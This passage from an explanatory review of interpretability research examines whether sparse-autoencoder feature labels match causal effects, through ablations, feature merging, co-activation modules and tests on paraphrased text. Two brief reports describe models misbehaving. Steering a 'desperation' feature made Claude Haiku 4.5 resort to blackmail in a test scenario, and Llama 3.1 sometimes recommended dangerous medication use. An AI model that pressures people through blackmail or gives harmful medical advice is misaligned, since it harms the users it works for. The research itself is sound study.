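Knowing exactly what activates a feature doesn't tell us how much it affects the output. Features that respond to a single word are the easiest to label correctly, so Cho and colleagues zeroed many of them and measured the change in the model's score for that word. The score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, as the labels would suggest, but most of the individual effects were small. Removing a feature for a number changed the score by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, while removing one for an ordinary noun did so in only 13%.

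The effect also depended on the dictionary. With LlamaScope, a public collection of dictionaries, the word's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor of two of its original value in 96–98% of cases. A correct label therefore did not reliably show whether the model needed the feature.

Other features have a clear effect on the output, although the texts that activate them have no simple description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. To cover such cases, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) writes labels from the output tokens that a feature promotes. These labels described a feature's effect on the output better than the usual labels did, and combining the two kinds gave the best results overall.

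Projecting a decoder direction onto the output tokens takes little compute and helps find what a feature promotes, but it works best late in the model. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in the middle layers, neither this projection nor the activating texts reliably describe the feature's effect. Its method instead intervenes on the feature in texts where it is already active and records which output scores change.

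Some features have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed each feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features had an effect in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied in only a few ways. Features that help the model copy words or follow rules had scattered effects. In one task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. A feature that supports this has a consistent role, but no list of output words would describe it, because it would promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next.

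### Two features for "green"

Features can also have similar activating texts and promote similar tokens, yet differ in their effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied two cross-layer transcoder features, A and B, that are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" with an instruction to answer in one word. Both are in the middle layers and active on the same token. Their top-activating texts are similar, mainly code that mentions green, and the output tokens they promote most are all related to green. Inhibiting Feature B changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A doesn't change the answer.

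To explain the difference, Goel and colleagues ranked each feature's downstream connections by TWERA, the virtual weight rescaled by co-activation. Feature A feeds into features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. Some of these features predict the next digits of a code, and others respond to settings such as "success: #6dbe5b". Feature B feeds into features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

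These connections suggested a prompt on which Feature A should matter. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). They don't report the effect of inhibiting Feature B on this prompt, so B may contribute to both answers. But the result shows that the model uses Feature A, which nobody could have learned from the grass prompt alone.

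In a second example, the model answers "blue" when asked for the colour of a sapphire, and three active features look as if they could be responsible. Based on other evidence, including the features' downstream connections, the researchers think that one is for naming blue, one is for the red, green and blue values that specify a colour in code, and one is for colour in general. Of the three, only the first changes the answer when inhibited, and the model then answers "red".

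To test the idea more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group look alike by the usual evidence, but inhibiting only one of them changes the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. To average out any effect of order, they placed the correct feature in each position twice. The score is:

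normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means Opus always ranked the correct feature first, and random ordering gives 0.5. The last column converts each score to an average position in a group of five.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Position out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 | 2.83 |
| Activating texts and output tokens | 0.446 | 2.78 |
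| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.52 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.42 |
| Random ordering | 0.5 | 3 |

Adding downstream features helped much more than adding output tokens. Even with all the information, Opus ranked the correct feature only about half a place higher than chance would in a group of five. There were also only ten groups, so moving the correct feature from last place to first in one of them would improve the average by 0.1, nearly the whole difference between the first row and the fourth.

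The score for activating texts is near chance partly because the researchers chose groups whose features look alike, so it doesn't mean that labels are nearly useless for choosing among features in general. Downstream connections also have weaknesses, since people have to interpret the downstream features in the usual way and TWERA favours features that are active on the same text.

Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest and the problem "far from solved". Readers should treat the collection's results like "preliminary experiments" that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper, according to its introduction. The researchers also tested several "desperation" features. Only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, and strengthening it made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Strengthening the others had no effect.

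### Labels built from weights and circuits

Goel and colleagues suggest adding downstream connections to automatic labelling. *Circuit Insights* had already built labels from a model's connections, though mostly from those leading into a feature. Its first method lists the words that reach a feature through unusually large weights and keeps those that activate the feature on their own. This produced labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

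The researchers scored the labels on about 250 features per layer. A language model wrote new texts from each label, and those written from the weight-based labels generally activated the feature as well as those written from the usual labels, or better. The weight-based labels did worse on purity, which is high when a feature is active mainly on texts that match its label. A feature labeled "court" may also be active in contexts that a list of words can't capture. Where the weights gave no label, the usual labels were poor too, so the method mainly helps with features that were already easy to describe. In Gemma and Llama, such features were less common in the middle layers, where many of the more abstract features are.

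A second method handles features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through attention, hides the other words, and groups the texts by the components that contributed. A language model then describes each group. One layer-12 feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on tokens with no clear pattern, but the contributing tokens included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggested that it responds to things mentioned earlier in the text. A layer-21 feature is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of". The usual method could easily have labeled either feature by the topics of its top texts.

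These methods improved descriptions of a feature's inputs more clearly than descriptions of its effects. The researchers also measured faithfulness, meaning how far changing the feature moves the output in the direction its label implies. Every method scored low, including the usual one. They attribute this partly to redundancy, since changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect.

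*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels a feature by inserting its decoder direction into a language model trained to describe features. This can save work because writing a label doesn't require activating texts, but the training examples and the labels used for scoring do come from such texts. Agreement with those labels therefore isn't evidence that the method captures a feature's causal role.

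### Merging features with similar labels

An attribution graph for a short prompt can contain hundreds of active features, so researchers merge those that seem to have the same role into a single node, often called a supernode. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they might merge all the features about Texas. Merging makes the graph short enough to read and can rejoin the fragments of a split feature. Ablating the whole group also leaves fewer redundant features that could take over its role.

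Annotating an attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the work by having a language model group features by their labels, for 3–6 cents per graph of about 80 features. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They gave a language model a description of a group and ten feature labels, only one of them from that group. The model picked the right label 80.8% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, 66.6% for the human groups and 22.1% for random groups.

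A high score on that test is unsurprising because the method groups features by how well their labels fit together, which is also what the test measures. In a more informative second test, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and strengthening them raised it. This is evidence that each group as a whole plays a causal role, but not that every feature in it does. Patel and colleagues also note that the method ignores the features' layers, positions and connections, and that on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

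Merging features by label would probably combine the two "green" features, although only Feature B affects the answer about grass. Merging is even more misleading when the features have opposite effects. Suppose one feature raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 2. The merged node has a net effect of 1 and looks like a minor contributor, but removing either feature alone would change the score more than removing both.

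Arora and colleagues often found neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects, so *ADAG* groups neurons without using labels. It measures how similar two neurons are in the input words they depend on (s) and in the outputs they promote or suppress (t). It then sets negative values to zero and combines the two as 2st/(s + t), so neurons must be alike in both respects to count as similar. If s is 0.9 and t is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

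On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, 0.1% of the feature pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% to 20.2% for three standard clustering methods. None of these methods used labels, so the figures don't show how often merging by label combines features with opposite effects.

Such a merger could hide opposite causal effects, as an experiment on harmful medical advice shows. Llama 3.1 sometimes recommends something dangerous when prompted by a user who is in a hurry and has five pills left. *ADAG* produced one group of neurons labeled "pills safety redirect" and another labeled "medication safety deflection". Without intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful. Setting the first group to zero raised this to 88%, while setting the second to zero lowered it to 0%. A researcher who merged the two under "safety" would have combined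 neurons that help prevent the harmful advice with neurons that seem to help produce it.

### Testing merged groups with random controls

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by comparing their activity on several related prompts, called probes. A language model writes four or five probes for each original prompt, and fixed rules give each feature a role and a name. On the Dallas prompt, one feature looked like a detector for "is" because it was active on that word. On the probes, it was also active on other words just before "capital", such as "the" and "as", so the rules classified it as a feature that promotes "capital". Features with the same role and name form one node.

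They then tested whether they could change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing nodes for the first state, its city or its capital and strengthening the corresponding nodes for the second. They counted a swap as successful if the model produced the new answer. As a control, they repeated each swap with random features from outside the relevant nodes, matching the number of features at each layer.

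| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled nodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The gap is strong evidence that the names capture something about what the groups do. The features' amount of influence doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers chose features by their influence on the output rather than by name, only 4.2% of the swaps for capitals and 4.4% for books succeeded. All these figures count the best result from several combinations of nodes and strengths, so a single fixed intervention would succeed less often.

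The control also showed that suppressing the original answer is a poor test on its own. In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed that answer more than the labelled nodes did, but didn't lead the model to the new answer.

A successful swap doesn't show that every feature in a node belongs there. For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 features into eight nodes, while a human annotator had put 21 into five. When the intended new answer was Austin, swaps using the automatic nodes succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, and swaps using the human ones succeeded for 38, so many of the 458 features may add little to the swap's success.

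### Modules found through co-activation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features by their activity instead of their labels. For each prompt, they took the most active features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and linked those in neighbouring layers whose activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each remaining set of connected features formed a module, and they identified modules for countries, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city".

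Removing the China module from a question about its capital changed the top prediction from "Beijing" to "Madrid", followed by other capitals. The model had lost the country but still predicted capitals. The researchers then removed one module while strengthening another. On questions about countries, this produced the expected answer in 96% of cases when they changed the country, 93% when they changed the relation and 90% when they changed both. Using only the most influential feature for each country or relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%. Modules for verbs succeeded much less often, in 48%, 23% and 19% of cases.

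Deng and colleagues chose some of the modules based on the effects of removing them, so part of this success is unsurprising. But they measured it on prompts worded differently from those they used to find the modules.

A search by label would have missed some of these modules, because none of those from prompts about Spain had a feature whose label mentioned Spain. Some modules for the word "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland, and some for translation included features with labels about programming. These features would have looked like errors to a researcher who required matching themes.

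The effect of a module on the answer is much better established than the links between its features. In a short prompt, two features that are active only on the token "China" have a correlation of 1, whether or not one depends on the other. Ablating the whole module tests the features' combined effect, which could be just as large if each feature affected the output separately and none affected the others.

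### Comparing labels with effects over many pairs

None of these studies checks, over many pairs of features, how the similarity of their labels relates to the strength of their link or to the effect of an ablation. Cho and colleagues compared the similarity of labels across layers with the similarity of decoder directions, but the latter mainly identifies copies.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study of vision models, Li (2026) removed a feature from one dictionary and, separately, its closest match by decoder direction from a dictionary with another seed. Li counted the two effects as equivalent if they differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs met this standard, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none did when Li shuffled the matches. Li also planned to check whether features with equivalent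 effects kept the same name, but too few features corresponded to an annotated object to tell.

The ablations by Balcells and colleagues could be adapted to test whether label similarity predicts dependence between features. For each measure of co-activation, they sorted pairs of features in neighbouring layers into ten bands of similarity, sampled ten pairs from each band, and ablated the upstream feature. The average effect rose with every measure, though least with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens that activate both features by the number that activate at least one. The adapted test would sort pairs by label similarity instead. It would have to treat copies separately and hold co-activation constant, since either could make labels match even if the model didn't compute one feature from the other.

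## Testing whether shared words explain a link

U and D might look related only because both are active on the word "court". Researchers can test this by changing a text's words but keeping its subject, or changing its subject but keeping the words, and seeing which change affects each feature. Ma and colleagues did this on a large scale with individual features that seemed to represent reasoning, but the method can be extended to a linked pair.

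### Inserting a few words into unrelated text

The theorem described earlier suggests that a dictionary keeps a recurring word more easily than the varied behaviour that the word accompanies. To test this in practice, Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a rule for ranking features. They used 14 for the main experiment, six to repeat it on other models and two to try other ranking rules.

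Each configuration started from a contrast between 1,000 texts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts, all cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning came from either difficult maths problems or general questions. The researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in every text and calculated Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept up to 100 features with the largest d. In the main experiment, these candidates had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text. But a feature for the word "wait" could also pass this test, because people and models often write "wait" when they reason.

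The researchers then found the words and short phrases on which each candidate was most active, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them or swapping them for random words. For each method, they compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, and classified the feature by its largest effect:

| Effect of the inserted words | Threshold | Share of candidates in the main experiment |
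|---|---|---|
| Large | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Medium | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Small | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | d below 0.2, or p ≥ 0.05 | 10–55% |

The main result is that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the inserted words, counting all effects that were small or larger. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1–8% of candidates showed a large effect, so for those models "activated by a few words" often means a modest rise in activation.

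With 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even as the best of eight attempts. A more serious weakness is that the comparison texts had nothing inserted. In the one configuration with a breakdown by method, putting words at the start worked best for about 70% of features, and some features are unusually active at the start of any text. Inserting random words in the same places would have shown how much the particular words mattered.

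In that configuration (layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with maths problems), the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. A few features with very large activations probably account for much of the match between the means.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

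A feature that ignores a few inserted words may still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 of the remaining candidates from each configuration and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to separate each feature from reasoning:

1. Gemini saw the feature's top words and some reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed what the feature detects.
2. It wrote texts that fitted this pattern but contained no reasoning. A text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached more than half its highest activation on the original reasoning texts.
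3. It paraphrased the reasoning texts, keeping their meaning. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activation.
4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each type per round, and stopped once it had three successes of each type.

In the main experiment, Gemini classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236. One feature had seemed to respond to step-by-step problem solving. But it was also strongly active on instructions for packing china that used the words "separately" and "individually", and nearly inactive on reasoning paraphrased without such words.

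The search ended after three successes of each type, out of as many as 50 attempts, so it shows that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. Some paraphrases also changed more than the vocabulary. One original text works through a subtraction problem in the first person, beginning "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". Its paraphrase begins "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" and summarises the solution. A feature that tracks working something out could reasonably be less active on a summary.

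The definition of a reasoning feature was also strict. The feature had to be active on reasoning, stay mostly inactive on other text with the same phrases, and remain stable when the wording changed. A feature that responded both to reasoning and to the word "therefore" would fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed features may exist, and that a model may spread information about reasoning over many features. But another of their results supports their suspicion without relying on this definition. In the Gemma 3 models, the maths problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. General reasoning features should have appeared in both lists more often.

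They also steered Gemma-3-12B by strengthening three top candidate features. Its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, but they don't consider steering a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

Some features still distinguish texts after paraphrasing. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features for personality traits, then had a language model reword all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The selected features still passed the original thresholds. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 texts that expressed the trait and 20 that didn't. The openness feature separated the texts less well, at 208 and 113. This is compatible with the Gemini finding, because this test measured whether a feature still separates the texts on average after rewording, while Gemini was used to search for particular rewordings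 that would stop a feature from activating.

In TopK dictionaries, a feature can also become inactive after a paraphrase because other features scored slightly higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how often these dictionaries kept a feature active when the wording changed. For rare features in GPT-2, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of features allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128. Active features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. One rare feature became inactive after falling only from rank 128 to rank 155. These figures come from activations averaged over a whole text, so the rates for single tokens may differ. As with ablations, it helps to record the feature's score before selection.

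### The same word with another meaning

Inserting words can produce broken sentences. A more natural test uses ordinary sentences in which the same word has another meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They used 407 words with several senses and measured how similar the MLP neurons' activations were at the target word. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning. They summarise the difference as:

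(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

A positive value means that the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2 the value fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, but it stayed above zero at every layer in every model. A feature in a late layer may therefore still respond mainly to a word.

Ait Hou and Hwa also report that 18–36% of the active features in sparse autoencoders responded about equally to two senses of a word. They interpret these features as responding to the word's form, but their test doesn't establish this, because a feature that ignores both the word and its meaning would give the same result. Their main example is active on 47.5% of all inputs and doesn't distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", so it is very unlikely to be a detector for any of them. Distinguishing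 features that respond to a word from features that ignore it requires texts that don't contain the word.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) provides a source of such sentences. The researchers selected 1,112 pairs from an existing dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" beyond the Earth and "space" between teeth. In GPT-2 small, the most active feature differed between meanings more often from around layer 6 onward, and more often in the attention output than in the MLP output or residual stream. The attention result fits the idea that attention brings in the context that determines a word's meaning. But a dictionary with random activations would score best on this measure, so the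 researchers recommend also checking that the same meaning activates the same feature.

### Four kinds of text for a pair of features

The same approach can test the link from U to D. The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented. It uses four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Theme with the shared word | "The claim failed in court" |
| Theme without the shared word | "The plaintiffs settled for an undisclosed sum" |
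| Shared word in another sense | "They swept the tennis court" |
| Neither | "Simmer the sauce for ten minutes" |

A researcher would write many texts of each kind. The model reads from left to right, so the words that settle the meaning of "court" should come before it. A language model could help write the texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then measured how many of the new texts also activated it. In preliminary experiments, adding the feature's label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, so it may be better to prompt with examples alone.

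The researcher then runs the model on every text twice, once normally and once with U set to zero at every token, and records D both times at the token where it was highest in the normal run. Three possible patterns are:

| Interpretation | U | Theme with "court" | Theme without "court" | "Tennis court" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features follow the word | Intact | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
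| | Ablated | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| D tracks the theme and depends on U | Intact | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| | Ablated | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D depends on U through the word | Intact | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| | Ablated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top pattern, "court" adds 7 to D's activation whether or not the text is about law, while the legal subject adds only 1. Ablating U doesn't change D's activation, even though U is active on "court". Unless another feature compensated for the loss, the word must affect D through a route that doesn't involve U.

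In the middle pattern, the legal subject adds 7 to D and the word "court" adds only 1. Ablating U lowers D by 5 on both kinds of legal text, so D tracks the theme and depends on U. Ablating U can only have an effect where U is active, so the fall from 7 to 2 on legal text without "court" means that U also responds to something else in legal text and that its label is too narrow. If U were active only on "court", D would stay at 7 on those texts, and the values after ablation would be 3, 7, 1 and 0. D would then track the theme but depend on U only when the word was present. The researcher should therefore record U's activation on all four kinds of text.

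The bottom pattern has the same values as the top one until the researcher ablates U. D then loses 6 of its 8 units on legal text and 6 of its 7 on tennis text, so most of the word's influence on D passes through U. Two features can respond to the same word and still be linked, so a researcher who stopped after finding that both follow "court" would have dismissed a real link.

Values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 with U intact would instead mean that D needs both the word and a legal setting, like the feature that Balcells and colleagues found for "evidence" in court. Averaging the values would hide this because the word and the theme would appear to contribute equally.

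The design only rules out the word it tests. Legal text without "court" still contains words like "plaintiff", and D may be responding to many such words. To check, the researcher could insert D's other top words into recipes, as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning words, and write legal texts that avoid all of them. If D is inactive on the recipes but active on the legal texts, it is more likely to track the theme. The ablations also need the controls described earlier.

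### Cheaper screens

The simplest comparison is between the tokens on which the two features are most active, which researchers usually already have. Cho and colleagues measure a feature's lexical purity, which is the share of its top 20 tokens that are one word or its close variants. If U and D both have high purity for "court", the shared word is an obvious explanation for their resemblance.

For features with more varied tokens, a researcher can count how often each token appears and take the cosine of the two lists of counts. If U's top 20 tokens are all "court", and D's are "court" 8 times, "plaintiff" 6 times and "sued" 6 times, the cosine is 8/√(8² + 6² + 6²), or 0.69. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) used a similar measure to group features in GPT-2 small. The groups matched broad token types, such as letters or punctuation,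 in 85.4% of cases, compared with 75.4% for groups based on decoder directions. The token-based groups did better partly because the paper assigned the types from the same tokens.

Comparing top tokens can miss a shared word that attention brings in from elsewhere in the text, as in the earlier example where D is active on "sum". Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues count the tokens around each strong activation, which helps if the shared word is nearby. Comparing top tokens also leaves out weaker activations, and a high overlap fits both the top and bottom patterns in the table.

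A language model can also judge whether a rule about words is enough to explain a feature's top texts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives the model ten strong activations. A feature passes if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of them and no single rule about wording or form is sufficient. The probes that Birardi and Paulo use can also separate features that peak on one word from those that peak on a family of related words. Both methods are quick, but unlike Gemini, neither searches for texts that would contradict its answer.

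A researcher can also screen links by converting the two features' labels into sentence embeddings and taking their cosine similarity. The score needs to be compared with a baseline of randomly paired features from the same two layers. A similarity of 0.6 is notable if random pairs average 0.15, but not if they average 0.55. Even a high score doesn't establish whether the features share a theme or only a word, because labels often name the word. Cho and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the label contained the top token for 64% of single-word features, compared with 8% of other features.

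Labels can also make features seem more distinct than they are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compared five coffee-related features using terms chosen to match each one's description. If the descriptions had been accurate, each feature should have responded most to its own terms, but there was no clear pattern of this kind.

The last screen is to measure the correlation between U and D only within texts that contain the shared word. In this invented example, the word is present in every legal and tennis text:

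| Text | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| Two legal texts | 10 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Two tennis texts | 10 and 8 | 1 and 1 |
| Four texts without "court" | All 0 | All 0 |

Across all eight texts, the correlation is 0.66. Within the four that contain "court", it is zero, so the presence of the word accounts for the overall correlation. If a clear correlation had remained, something else would have to be involved, but that could be another shared word or the general subject.

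A correlation of zero doesn't rule out dependence either. In the bottom pattern of the four-text design, U could have nearly the same activation on every "court", so it would hardly correlate with D within those texts. Ablating U would still remove most of D's activation.

### From cheap tests to costly ones

For most pairs, it makes sense to run the tests in this order:

| Test | Result | What a researcher can claim |
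|---|---|---|
| Compare top tokens | High overlap | The features share vocabulary where they are most active |
| Compare labels with random pairs from the same layers | Similarity well above the baseline | The features' descriptions are unusually alike |
| Correlate activations within texts that contain the shared word | Clear correlation | The word's presence alone doesn't explain why the features are active together |
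| Run the four kinds of text with U intact | D follows the word or the theme | D responds mainly to that word, or to the subject even without it |
| Repeat with U ablated and with controls | D's score falls more than with the controls | D depends on U on those kinds of text |
| Search for counterexamples and paraphrases, with U intact and ablated | The pattern holds | The interpretation has survived deliberate attempts to refute it |

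Comparing tokens and labels takes little computation if the top-activating texts are already available. The search takes the most computation. Ma and colleagues needed about two hours per configuration on one GPU, for up to 20 features at a time.

The quick tests are useful for choosing among thousands of links, but failing one isn't a reason to reject a particular link. The "Michael Jordan" and "can't answer" features would fail the comparisons of tokens and labels, even though one suppresses the other. A researcher who only wants to know whether D depends on U can go straight to the ablation, as long as U is active on some of the texts. Showing that the dependence is direct also requires the freezing test described earlier.
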